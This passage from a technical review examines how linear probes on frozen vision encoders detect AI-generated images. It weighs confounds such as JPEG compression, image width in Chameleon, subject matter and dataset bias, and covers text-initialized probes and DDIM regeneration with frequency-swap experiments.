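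A badly placed threshold could again explain this, but Zhou and colleagues report accuracies without AUC, so we can't tell from their tables. Lee and colleagues report both accuracy and average precision for a probe on Perception Encoder, trained on a collection whose photographs came from ImageNet, COCO and LSUN. On SocialRF, another of the in-the-wild sets, the probe correctly classified 99.5% of the generated images but only 41.8% of the real ones. Its average precision was still 95.3%. After they added 5,000 recent, high-quality photographs to the training set, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 96.3%.

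So the choice of photographs matters for the newest encoders too. ImageNet pictures are old and mostly small. A probe trained only on such photographs has no examples of real pictures that are sharp and high-resolution.

Training images can also affect the ranking. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* includes a linear layer on a smaller frozen DINOv3, trained on XPlainVerse, which contains many locally edited pictures. Its AUC was 0.986 on five GenImage generators but only 0.689 on Chameleon. Zhou and colleagues' DINOv3 probe, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, classified 91.4% of Chameleon correctly. The difference in network size may explain some of this, but a good encoder evidently does not guarantee that every training set yields a direction that works on other datasets.

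### Recaptured and reposted images

The probes do worse on images that have been recaptured from a screen or print, or sent through social media. Zhou and colleagues tested this on RRDataset, which contains the original files and both kinds of copies. The table gives the share of generated images that each probe detected.

| Probe | Originals (%) | Recaptured (%) | Sent through social media (%) |
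|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 94.9 | 54.8 | 68.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 93.1 | 55.9 | 70.4 |

Most real images were still classified as real, except with SigLIP 2, which classified only 49.0% of those sent through social media correctly. The performance of specialized detectors fell far more. SAFE, for example, detected 79.2% of the original generated images, 6.6% of the recaptured ones and 0.9% of those from social media. The encoders' features must therefore include some information about an image's origin that survives rephotographing and some that does not. Tests of units with generated images normally use images straight from the generator, where the difference from real images is largest.

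These probes also detect hardly any autoencoder copies, and they do little better than chance on photographs in which a diffusion model has repainted one region. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second failure to pooling, because averaging over the whole picture dilutes the contribution of the small altered region.

### Evidence that pretraining included generated images

Zhou and colleagues first counted links to Civitai and Liblib, two sites for sharing AI-generated pictures, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The number of links rose rapidly from 2023. Recent web data used to train an encoder therefore probably includes generated images, though the link counts don't show how many. The counts are also less informative about DINOv3, because its training pictures came largely from Instagram.

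Encoders trained with captions allow a more direct test, because they place images and texts in the same space. Zhou and colleagues listed terms about authenticity ("real", "AI generated"), terms about content ("sunset", "portrait") and names of generators and datasets. For each collection, they looked for the terms closest to the generated images. To limit the risk that an encoder had been trained on the pictures, they also gathered 3,000 new ones from a Midjourney forum on Reddit in late 2025.

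| Encoder | Closest term, Chameleon | Closest term, new Midjourney images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | modern design (0.63) | urban (0.33) |
| SigLIP (2023) | unaltered (0.32) | fake (0.28) |
| MetaCLIP (2023) | AI generated (0.68) | midjourney_images (0.60) |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | genuine (0.39) | urban (0.21) |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | AI generated (0.86) | midjourney_images (0.72) |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025) | AI generated (0.83) | midjourney_images (0.62) |

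The high scores are hard to explain unless the encoder was trained on such images paired with such words. The low scores mean little, because an encoder can also match images to names that are newer than it is. CLIP's second-best match for the Midjourney images was "midjourney_images", with a score of 0.26, although CLIP is older than Midjourney. On another collection, the best match for SigLIP, from 2023, was "AIGIBench", the name of a benchmark that appeared in 2025.

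DINOv3 has no text network, so Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of it with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture. They fitted a linear probe to the usual version, pretrained on web images, and another to a version pretrained on 493 million satellite images, which should include no generated ones.

| Pretraining images | GenImage accuracy (%) | Chameleon, real images correct (%) | Chameleon, generated images found (%) |
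|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 96.5 | 93.3 | 89.5 |
| Satellite | 70.6 | 94.8 | 12.1 |

The probe on the satellite-pretrained model classified nearly every image in Chameleon as real. Zhou and colleagues write that this "proves" that the model misses generated images because its pretraining did not include any. But elsewhere in the paper they say that retraining such large networks under controlled conditions is infeasible and that they make no definitive causal claim.

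### Why exposure is not a sufficient explanation

The more careful statement is the right one because satellite pretraining excludes not only generated images but also faces, rooms, animals and ordinary photographs of any kind. The encoder's features may simply describe such pictures poorly. It also had fewer than a third as many training images. A cleaner test would pretrain the same network twice on the same photographs, once with generated images mixed in and once without.

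The 70.6% on GenImage does not show that satellite features generalize either, because a probe that was perfect on the three easy sets and guessed on the other five would score about 69%. The result does suggest that a probe can detect some difference between Stable Diffusion images and photographs using features from an encoder trained on neither, although the difference could be in subject matter or file properties.

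The two versions of SigLIP are a problem for the exposure account. SigLIP 2 was 21 points better than SigLIP in the wild and 9 points better on GenImage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2 doesn't connect generated images with "AI generated" because its training data, a Google collection called WebLI, dates from 2022. But the first SigLIP also learned from WebLI. If the collection did not change much between the two, newer pictures can't explain the improvement, which must come from the training method or the size of the network. The probe on SigLIP 2 also reached 82.2% in the wild, which shows that a probe can do well on an encoder that lacks the text association.

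The 2023 MetaCLIP already matched Chameleon's generated images to the phrase "AI generated", and it did the same on SocialRF with a score of 0.90. Yet its linear probe reached only 65.4% on images in the wild. An encoder can therefore associate generated images with this phrase even when a probe trained on one generator fails to use that association.

The AIGI-Now results also fit poorly with the idea that newer training data steadily improves detection. The 2023 versions of MetaCLIP and SigLIP score about as well as their successors, and the old MetaCLIP does better than DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues describe some of the benchmark's generators as unseen during pretraining, so an encoder evidently doesn't need to have seen a particular generator's images for a probe to detect them. Only the 2023 method fails, at 53.1%, and its old version of CLIP may not be the reason. Cai and colleagues fitted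 an ordinary probe to OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP trained on web data published in 2022, and it reached 86.3% on the same benchmark. They used the largest network available, so size may have helped.

CLIP is another difficulty for the idea that encoders learned from generated images on the web. Its pretraining data predates the diffusion models whose images Ojha and colleagues' probe recognized, so CLIP can't have learned what those models' images look like through exposure to them.

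An encoder pretrained on even older pictures gives a weaker version of the same result. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* compares eight frozen encoders, each with the same small transformer on top instead of a linear layer. The transformers were trained on XPlainVerse and tested on five GenImage generators. I-JEPA, which was pretrained only on ImageNet, had a mean AUC of 0.719. ImageNet's photographs are older than all five generators, so an encoder can pick up some of the signal without seeing generated images in pretraining. However, CLIP scored much higher at 0.881, as did DINOv2 at 0.947 and DINOv3 at 0.988.

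That paper instead suggests that the DINO models score high because they learn to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. I-JEPA and the video encoder V-JEPA 2 also learn without captions, but they do so by predicting the features of missing parts, and they did worst. This comparison is inconclusive because the encoders also learned from different collections, and DINOv3's was the largest and most recent of the DINO family. Exposure to generated images probably contributes to the high scores of 2025, at least for the encoders that match those images to the right words. Better training methods and larger networks likely contribute too, but no experiment has measured how much each factor contributes.

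### A direction that an ordinary probe misses

Cai and colleagues found in August 2026 that Perception Encoder's features separate real from generated images better than DINOv3's, even though DINOv3 leads in the table. They took features of real and generated images from the in-the-wild collections and used linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction along which two labelled groups differ most relative to their spread. The scores of the two groups overlapped by 1.1% for Perception Encoder and 9.0% for DINOv3. But when they fitted ordinary probes to Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested them on nine in-the-wild sets, Perception Encoder averaged 84.8% and DINOv3 94.3%.

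The two results are compatible because they concern different directions. The analysis used labelled in-the-wild images to choose its direction, whereas the probe was trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and ImageNet photographs. Perception Encoder's features contain a direction that separates the in-the-wild images very well, but training the probe did not find it. Perception Encoder's probe was 100.0% accurate on test images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. When the classes are that far apart, many hyperplanes separate the training images, and little in training favours one that also works on images from other sources.

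Lee and colleagues also found Perception Encoder ahead. They trained probes on 40,000 images from AIGIBench, whose generated training images come from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on images from many other generators. Perception Encoder reached 95.4%, SigLIP 2 87.4% and DINOv3 83.8%. However, their DINOv3 was much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version, while their Perception Encoder was larger than the one Zhou and colleagues used. Which type of pretraining seems to produce the best features for this task therefore depends on the model sizes, training images and test sets compared.

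Cai and colleagues used text to choose a better direction. Let $t_{\text{AI}}$ and $t_{\text{photo}}$ be the vectors that the text network gives for "AI generated" and "a real photo", each scaled to length 1. Instead of starting from random weights, they start the probe from

$$w_0 = t_{\text{AI}} - t_{\text{photo}},$$

so that an image scores high if its features lie closer to the first text than to the second. In practice they keep a separate weight vector for each class, which gives the same initial decisions. They then train on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images as before, but at a fiftieth of the usual learning rate. The result is still a linear probe on a frozen encoder. With enough training the starting point should matter little, but two gentle passes through the data leave the weights near where they began.

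They tried this on Perception Encoder and on MoEViE, a 2026 encoder that also learned from captions. The table gives mean accuracy on the nine in-the-wild sets.

| Starting weights and training | Perception Encoder (%) | MoEViE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, usual learning rate | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Random start, low learning rate | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| "AI generated" and "a real photo", no training | 86.5 | 91.6 |
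| "AI generated" and "a real photo", trained | 92.9 | 98.5 |
| "sunset" and "landscape", trained | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| The correct texts with the classes swapped, trained | 38.7 | 37.5 |

Part of MoEViE's 17-point gain came from the lower learning rate, since the random start improved by 6.5 points at that rate, and the rest came from the choice of words. Replacing the linear layer with a larger classifier helped less, reaching 85.0% for Perception Encoder and 90.2% for MoEViE, so the ordinary probes mainly lacked a good direction.

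The untrained row is the best evidence that these encoders learned about generated images from captions. The term lists of Zhou and colleagues covered only generated images, so they don't show whether photographs match "AI generated" just as well. Here the two texts classify about nine in ten real and generated images correctly, without any labelled training images. When Cai and colleagues gave other encoders the same start, MetaCLIP 2 improved, SigLIP 2 stayed the same and OpenCLIP got worse. The three encoders that benefited are the ones whose closest term for Chameleon's generated images is "AI generated".

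Even with a good direction, choosing a threshold remains difficult. In one variant, Cai and colleagues started Perception Encoder's probe from the "AI generated" vector alone, and no single threshold worked well for both in-the-wild images and four standard benchmarks, including GenImage and AIGI-Now. Raising the threshold from 0.040 to 0.075 increased accuracy in the wild from 77.1% to 96.6% but lowered accuracy on the benchmarks from 95.1% to 87.7%.

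It is less clear what the text direction responds to in a picture. On AIGI-Now, the text start raised Perception Encoder's accuracy on the degraded half from 91.3% to 98.3% and left the other half almost unchanged, at about 98%. The gain came where compression or other damage had weakened the fine traces, which suggests that the text direction responds to coarser properties of the image. Pictures captioned "AI generated" are often of a certain kind, such as polished fantasy art or glossy portraits, and an encoder could learn to associate that look with the words.

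## Compression, image size and subject matter as rival explanations

A probe can learn from anything that differs between its two sets of training images. In most experiments the real images come from one collection and the generated ones from another, so they differ in file format, size and subject matter as well as in origin. A probe that has learned to label compressed images as real will keep scoring well as long as the test images differ in the same way. Researchers can check for this by matching the two classes on one of these properties and measuring how far the score falls.

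### JPEG photographs and PNG generated images

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block to frequencies and rounds them. A quality factor of up to 100 controls how coarse the rounding is. PNG keeps every pixel exactly. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined six datasets for detecting generated images. In all six, the generated images are PNG files. The real images are JPEG files in five of the datasets, and in the sixth they are mostly JPEG files later saved as PNG. The six include the test data of Ojha and colleagues and GenImage, which Zhou and colleagues used to train their probes.

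Grommelt and colleagues tested whether detectors use this difference by training a separate ResNet-50 for each of GenImage's eight generators and then compressing the test images. At a quality of 95, mean accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.91%, because the detectors classified most generated images as real.

To check whether compression was only destroying the generators' traces, the same study also compressed real photographs, which have none. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of uncompressed face photographs from the FFHQ collection as real. The share rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100.0% at quality 60. The detector had therefore learned to treat compression itself as a sign of a real image. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compares detectors on compressed and uncompressed collections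 of real images, and also finds questionable behaviour in some established detectors.

Image size was another cue. GenImage's generators produce square images with sides of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels, whereas most of its photographs measure roughly 450 to 550 pixels on each side. Grommelt and colleagues trained detectors on equally compressed images and tested them on photographs of different sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did well on most photographs but poorly on those with sides of 100 to 150 pixels. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024-pixel images, did worse on large photographs. They found no clear trend for Stable Diffusion, whose 512-pixel images are about as large as a typical photograph in the dataset.

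They then removed both differences from the training data. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each ImageNet class. This was possible only for the three generators with 512-pixel output, and it cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

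| Fully trained network | Original training data (%) | Equalized training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.68 | 82.74 |
| Swin-T, a vision transformer | 74.09 | 85.83 |

The figures are mean accuracies on all eight generators. If the networks had learned nothing except compression and size, equalizing these would have reduced accuracy to chance. Accuracy instead rose by more than 11 points, so GenImage's real and generated images also differ in some other way, which the networks learned better once the file properties were equalized. Accuracy did fall on other generators with 512-pixel output. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, which suggests that size had contributed to their earlier accuracy there, although the smaller training set may also have contributed to the drop.

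Training on equally compressed images did not make the networks robust to stronger compression. When Grommelt and colleagues equalized only compression, mean accuracy fell from 67.17% on test images saved at quality 95 to 55.07% on those saved at quality 60.

### Whether probes on frozen features use compression

Grommelt and colleagues tested only networks they had trained in full. No one seems to have fitted a linear probe to their equalized data, but three other experiments offer evidence on whether probes rely on compression.

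The most direct evidence comes from the half of the AIGI-Now benchmark in which real and generated images have the same file format. Zhou and colleagues trained their probes on the original GenImage files without blurring or compressing any of them, so the probes could have learned to label JPEGs as real. A probe that relied on this rule would give every image in that half of AIGI-Now the same label and score about 50%. Compression can't explain the probes' actual scores, which averaged 94.5% for MetaCLIP 2, 90.6% for Perception Encoder, 88.3% for SigLIP 2 and 84.0% for DINOv3 across the nine generators in that half.

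The 2023 CLIP method averaged 52.2% on the same images, as it would if it followed the compression rule. But it did no better on the degraded half, so it may just have lacked a direction in the features that separates these generators' images from real ones.

*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2023 CLIP probe with specialized detectors after retraining all of them on ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. With very light blur, the probe was 80.2% accurate and a detector called SAFE was 88.5% accurate. With JPEG compression at quality 95 instead, the probe scored 76.4% and SAFE 57.7%. Two other specialized detectors, AIDE and NPR, lost 14 and 8 points. The probe therefore depended less on whatever compression changes. This test can't show whether a detector uses compression as a cue or relies on evidence of generation that compression removes.

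In the third experiment, from *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) saved every GenImage test image as a JPEG of quality 95 and tested two classifiers that read the final layer of a frozen DINOv3. One was trained on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The other, SimLBR, is a detector by Dhakal and colleagues trained on 162,000 images of each kind. With thresholds that should wrongly flag 5% of photographs, the first detected 80.3% of the generated images and SimLBR detected 85.3%, averaged over the eight generators.

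These results look far better than the ResNet-50's near-chance accuracy under the same compression, but the comparison favors the frozen features. Pandey set each threshold using photographs that he had also saved again, so a shift that affected all the scores equally would not lower his accuracy, whereas Grommelt and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed. Pandey's two classifiers are also small three-layer networks rather than linear probes, and the images still differed in size.

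### Real images that are all 500 pixels wide

Chameleon, on which the newest encoders had done well, has a much stronger size cue than GenImage. Pandey found that all 14,863 of its real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of its 11,170 generated images is. Labeling an image as generated whenever it has a different width therefore catches 99.99% of the generated images with no false alarms.

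The released photographs also don't match the benchmark's published description, according to which the pictures range from 720p to 4K and the makers discarded any smaller than 448 by 448 pixels. None of the real images has a short side of 720 pixels or more, and 57.3% have one below 448. Pandey suggests that the makers may have saved fixed-width previews instead of the original files, but he couldn't verify this. Compression does little to distinguish real images from generated ones, since nearly all the files in both classes are JPEGs of quality 75.

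Software resizes or crops every picture to a fixed square before the encoder receives it, so the encoder is not given the original width as a number. But resizing can leave evidence of that width in the pixels. Reducing a 500-pixel photograph to 256 pixels merges about two pixels into one along each side, while reducing a 1,024-pixel generated image merges four into one. The results differ in sharpness and noise even if the originals did not. Most of Chameleon's real images are also landscape format and most of its generated ones are portrait, so resizing them to a square stretches their contents in opposite directions. Cropping avoids the stretching but removes different parts of the scene.

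To measure how much detectors benefit from this, Pandey gave each generated image the dimensions of a randomly chosen real one by cropping it to the same shape and resizing it to a width of 500 pixels. He then saved it as a JPEG of quality 75. He did not change the real images. After this, a classifier that uses only the dimensions performs at chance. The number of bytes per pixel still separates the classes slightly, with an AUC of 0.62, because it depends on what a picture shows.

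This procedure removes the size cue, but it also resizes and compresses the generated images again, which alone can weaken the evidence of their origin. Pandey therefore made a processing-only control, in which each generated image is resized by the same factor and compressed in the same way but keeps its shape and all of its content. The drop in probe performance from the original images to the control measures the effect of processing, and the further drop from the control to the size-matched images measures the effect of removing the size cue.

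SimLBR detected 84.0% of the original generated images and 75.8% of the size-matched ones. Processing accounts for 5.8 points of this drop and the size cue for 2.4. The classifier trained on 10,000 images of each kind lost 6.5 points to processing and less than one to the size cue. The 2.4 points may overstate the size cue's effect, because matching a picture's shape also crops it, typically to about two thirds of its area.

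Chameleon's width difference is therefore a serious flaw in the benchmark but has little effect on these classifiers. This is probably in part because they learned from GenImage, where Stable Diffusion's images and the photographs are about the same size. A probe fitted to Chameleon could learn the width difference and fail to generalize to other datasets.

### Two ways to match the size of a photograph

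Equalizing size can introduce a new difference, as Pandey found with the Synthbuster benchmark. It contains 1,000 images from each of nine generators, each made from a prompt describing one photograph in the RAISE collection. The photographs are about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide, whereas the generated images range from 256 by 256 to 2,688 by 1,536 pixels.

Pandey matched the size of each photograph to that of its generated counterpart in two ways. In one version he shrank the photograph, typically by a factor of 1.6 for the largest generated images and 12.8 for the smallest. In the other he cropped the middle of the photograph to that size without shrinking it. Shrinking changes the fine texture, and cropping leaves only a small part of the scene. He left the generated images at their original size and saved everything as JPEG at quality 95.

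He then compared SimLBR with his own detector, Déjà VAE-I, which uses intermediate layers of the same frozen DINOv3. He trained it on photographs and their autoencoder copies, with no generated images. Déjà VAE-I detected 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images than SimLBR when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped.

| Classifier on frozen DINOv3 features | Photographs shrunk (%) | Photographs cropped (%) |
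|---|---|---|
| SimLBR, final layer | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Trained on 10,000 images of each kind, final layer | 78.4 | 69.5 |
| Déjà VAE-I, intermediate layers | 84.5 | 68.2 |
| Déjà VAE-I, final layer | 85.7 | 86.3 |

The table gives the share of generated images detected, averaged over the nine generators, with thresholds set to flag 5% of the photographs. The generated images have the same scores in both columns. Changing the photographs changed the thresholds, which lowered Déjà VAE-I's detection rate by 16 points. Its scores for photographs evidently depend on how much they have been shrunk. In the first version, Pandey had shrunk the photographs matched to Adobe Firefly's images the least, and Déjà VAE-I wrongly flagged 14.6% of them.

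Anyone comparing a unit's activation on photographs and generated images also has to choose whether to shrink or crop the photographs. If the unit responds to fine texture, its origin shift could depend on that choice, and reporting the shift for both methods would show how much.

Despite this sensitivity, Synthbuster provides good evidence that compression and image size do not fully explain how the classifiers detect generated images. Its real and generated images have the same dimensions, the same final compression and similar subject matter, yet every classifier in the table detects at least two thirds of the generated images. Pandey also fitted a linear probe to the final layer, again using only photographs and autoencoder copies. It detected 90.4% of the generated images with shrunken photographs and 88.8% with cropped ones.

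The probe trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies could not have learned to use compression, image size or subject matter from its training data. Each copy shows the same scene as its photograph, at the same size, and Pandey applied the same random compression to both. He also included blurred photographs labelled as real, to keep the probe from treating blur as a sign of generation. But he ran this test after seeing his main results, and all the photographs come from one collection of camera images, so the test needs to be repeated on other collections.

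### Subject matter and the captions' null space

A probe can separate real from generated images by recognising subjects that differ between the two classes. But if both classes cover the same wide range of subjects, that variation acts as noise and makes a small difference due to origin harder to detect.

To examine this, Yan and colleagues made two datasets, each with 1,000 real images from LSUN and 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion XL. For the matched set, the captioning program BLIP described each real image, and Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from the description. The mismatched set combined randomly chosen real images with pictures generated from unrelated prompts. When they plotted CLIP's features with t-SNE, real and generated images formed distinct clusters in the mismatched set but were mixed together in the matched set. They conclude that CLIP separates the two classes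 well only when their subjects differ.

The plots show that subject matter strongly influences which images lie close together. Both sets draw their photographs from the same source and their generated images from the same generator, so differences in file format or size can't explain why only one set forms clusters. But Yan and colleagues did not fit a probe to either set, and Thakur and colleagues found that a probe can succeed even when real and generated images are mixed together in such a plot. Cozzolino and colleagues' probes also worked when the real and generated images shared captions.

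Yan and colleagues then tried to remove the subject matter from CLIP's features. Since CLIP matches images to captions, they use the caption's vector to estimate the part of the image vector that describes the subject. For a single caption with vector $v$ of length 1, removing this part from the image features $u$ gives

$$u' = u - (v \cdot u)\,v,$$

which is perpendicular to $v$. With several captions, let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are their vectors. Its null space is the set of all vectors $x$ with $Vx = 0$, meaning those perpendicular to every caption. A singular value decomposition, $V = M\Sigma N^{\top}$, supplies a set of perpendicular directions as the columns of $N$. Yan and colleagues discard the columns with nonzero singular values, which span the captions, and call the remaining ones $\tilde N$. The projection is then

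$$u' = P u, \qquad P = \tilde N \tilde N^{\top}.$$

The projection uses the captions of one batch at a time. A training batch has 32 images, so the projection removes at most 32 of CLIP's 768 dimensions.

To check that this removes information about the subject, they had CLIP classify ImageNet pictures by comparing them with class names. Its accuracy fell from 72.04% to 15.36%, still far above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The test also exaggerates the loss, because it compares images with text vectors and the projection removes specifically the directions that match text. A probe fitted to the projected features might still recognise many objects.

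When Yan and colleagues added the projection to the 2023 CLIP method, the share of generated images it detected rose from 66.8% to 80.7%, averaged over eight diffusion models. For ADM alone it rose from 12.7% to 59.5%. If the method had worked mainly by recognising subjects, the projection should have made it worse. They don't give the accuracy on real images for this comparison, so some of the gain could come from a threshold that classifies more images as generated. Their complete system, which also retrains the encoder slightly, had a mean accuracy of 93.2% with the projection and 87.5% without it.

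These results suggest that much of the information about whether an image is generated lies outside the directions that captions describe, and that subject matter is often noise for the probe. Subject matter could still be a cue, because a short caption leaves out lighting, composition, background objects and style, and generated images may differ from photographs in all of these. A stricter control would regenerate each photograph while keeping its content.

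### Telling one collection of real images from another

Two collections can match in format, size and subject and still differ in ways that nobody has listed. Torralba and Efros showed this in 2011 with an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image comes from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts that simple classifiers could do this using hand-designed descriptions of an image's edges and overall layout. Other researchers have since used the same test on collections of brain scans and licence plates.

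Liu and He repeated the experiment with modern networks in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). They chose YFCC, CC and DataComp, three large and diverse collections that they hoped would be less biased than older ones. A network trained to name the source of each image was right for 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. So if all the real images come from one collection and all the generated ones from elsewhere, good accuracy on held-out images is weak evidence that a classifier has found a difference between real and generated images.

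Grommelt and colleagues point out that a detector trained on GenImage could learn to distinguish the style of LAION from that of ImageNet, because the dataset's Stable Diffusion images come from a model trained on LAION and its photographs come from ImageNet. They recommend using photographs from the generator's own training collection as the real class. Ojha and colleagues had already done something close to this in their reversed test, where both the photographs and the generator's training data came from LAION. The probe from that test also worked on GAN images, so a difference between two photograph collections probably doesn't explain its success. The difference between JPEG and PNG files could still explain it.

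Tests on unseen generators and new photographs also make it less plausible that the probes are recognizing which collection an image came from, since a peculiarity of ImageNet should not help with pictures from a different source. But the choice of collection still affects the results. Yan and colleagues retrained the 2023 CLIP method, and their version correctly classified 92.3% of the real images in one benchmark but only 73.2% in another. The probes of Cozzolino and colleagues also did worse when LSUN photographs replaced COCO ones. A fitted origin direction may therefore partly reflect differences between collections.

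### What still needs retesting

The evidence against these rival explanations is strongest for the newer encoders. Probes on these encoders work on AIGI-Now images when the real and generated files share a format. Classifiers on a smaller DINOv3 still work on Synthbuster when format and size are equalized and subjects are roughly matched, and removing image width as a cue hardly affected them on Chameleon. But Zhou and colleagues' own probes have no published results on the size-matched version of Chameleon, and their GenImage scores come from real and generated files that still differ in format and size.

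The original CLIP results are less secure. Ojha and colleagues randomly compressed their training images, which reduces the difference in compression between photographs and generated images, but Grommelt and colleagues point out that some difference remains. The photographs have then gone through JPEG compression twice and the generated images only once, and a second compression changes a picture again. Nobody seems to have repeated the full test on 19 sets with equal formats and sizes, so some of the CLIP probe's success could come from differences in compression, format or size rather than from how the images were made.

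## Photographs regenerated by a diffusion model with their content kept

A diffusion model can produce a new version of a photograph that shows the same scene, which holds content fixed more strictly than a shared caption can. If a probe scores the new version higher than the photograph, the subject can't be the reason. Cozzolino and colleagues made this comparison in the 2026 paper where they revised their view of what CLIP probes depend on.

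### From a photograph towards noise and back

The experiment depends on DDIM, a way of running diffusion models that Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). Unlike earlier methods, DDIM adds no fresh random noise at each step, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. This makes it possible to run the process backwards and look for the noise that would produce a given photograph.

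Let $x_t$ be the picture at timestep $t$, where $x_0$ is clean and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The noise level $\beta_t$ rises from 0 at $t=0$ to nearly 1 at $t=T$. A trained network estimates the noise in $x_t$, and this estimate $\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)$ gives the picture at another timestep $\tau$:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{1-\beta_\tau}\left(\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)+\sqrt{\beta_\tau}\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t).$$

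The fraction in brackets is an estimate of the clean image, found by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. The formula then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise in the proportions for timestep $\tau$. Image generation uses $\tau$ smaller than $t$, so each step leaves less noise. DDIM inversion uses the same formula with $\tau$ larger than $t$, so each step adds noise that the network predicts rather than noise drawn at random.

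Inversion is approximate. Undoing a denoising step exactly requires the network's estimate for the noisier picture, but that picture has not been computed yet. The formula uses the estimate for the current picture instead, which is nearly right if the two pictures are similar, so smaller steps reduce the error. When Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated small test images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.0023 with 50 steps and 0.0001 with 500.

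Cozzolino and colleagues applied the procedure to 1,000 COCO photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Inversion moves the photograph's latent towards noise, to a chosen depth $k$. Ordinary DDIM steps then bring the latent back, and the decoder turns it into pixels. Inverting all the way to $T$ takes 50 steps, so a depth of $0.4T$ means 20 steps towards noise and 20 back.

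The depth $k$ sets how much of the picture the model regenerates, and the useful versions come from intermediate depths. At $k=0$ the model runs no diffusion steps, so the result is an autoencoder copy. At $k=T$ the model starts from almost pure noise, and the accumulated errors usually change the picture visibly, although it still fits the caption and keeps the overall style.

The models also received each photograph's caption as a prompt, with a guidance scale of 1, which means the prompt's effect is not exaggerated. Higher values exaggerate it and make the regenerated picture less faithful to the original. People normally generate images with higher values, however, so the regenerated photographs lack any traces that strong guidance leaves.

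### The score rises before the picture changes

The probes were linear classifiers on frozen encoders, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and ImageNet photographs. Their training data contained no regenerated photographs.

Cozzolino and colleagues measured how much each version differed from its original using the peak signal-to-noise ratio and LPIPS. The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends on the squared differences between pixels. LPIPS compares the pictures' features in a neural network and matches human judgements of similarity better. Both stayed almost constant up to about $k=0.5T$ and then worsened. The probe's average score rose much earlier and passed 0.5, the threshold for calling an image generated, while $k$ was still small. Cozzolino and colleagues describe scores as high even at depths below $0.04T$, or at most two of the 50 steps, whereas the pictures kept their content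 up to about $0.6T$.

Image size can't explain the rise, because every version has the same dimensions as its photograph. File format is also an unlikely explanation. The autoencoder replaces all the pixels of a JPEG photograph even at $k=0$, yet the DINOv3 probe classified 95.5% of photographs as real after they passed through it, compared with 97.9% before. Most of the change in score must therefore come from the diffusion steps.

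Regenerating a photograph also damages it slightly, and a probe might give high scores to any damaged picture. Cozzolino and colleagues checked this by blurring, resizing, compressing and adding noise to test images. The DINOv3 probe hardly ever classified the altered photographs as generated. Strong blur and noise instead made it miss more of the generated images.

This experiment comes closer than any other on these probes to changing only an image's origin. It shows that a probe can respond to diffusion when the image has no visible mistakes and its subject is unchanged. The same image pairs could serve as a control when measuring units.

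### Exchanging low and high frequencies

Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad changes in light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Filtering a generated image doesn't isolate the generator's trace at low frequencies, because the scene dominates there. Using two nearly identical versions of a scene avoids this problem, because swapping their low frequencies still produces a normal-looking picture.

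Cozzolino and colleagues took each photograph $x$ and its version $\tilde x$ regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 at $k=0.4T$. Let $F$ be the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and position of every wave, and let $M_c$ be a filter that keeps only frequencies below a cutoff $c$. The hybrid image is

$$h_c = F^{-1}\bigl[M_c\,F(x) + (1-M_c)\,F(\tilde x)\bigr].$$

At $c=0$ the hybrid is the regenerated version. As $c$ grows, more of its low frequencies come from the photograph. A second series of hybrids swaps $x$ and $\tilde x$.

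The score depended on which image supplied the low frequencies. When they came from the regenerated version and the high frequencies came from the photograph, the score rose quickly as the cutoff increased and levelled off at about 0.25. When the sources were swapped, the score fell. Taking only the band from 0 to 0.05 from the photograph was enough to change the decision from generated to real. DINOv3, DINOv3 trained with LoRA and MetaCLIP 2 all showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on whether the encoder learned from captions.

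If the cutoff is in cycles per pixel, the usual unit, the band up to 0.05 contains only waves at least 20 pixels long. These waves make up less than 1% of the frequency components in a square image. The detectors described earlier that look for regular peaks in the spectrum mostly use much finer detail.

The test included only images whose regenerated version the probe classified as generated more than half the time. Some selection like this is necessary, because a swap can't reverse a decision that regeneration never changed. But the result applies only to photographs on which regeneration had a strong effect, and a weaker trace could be distributed differently across frequencies.

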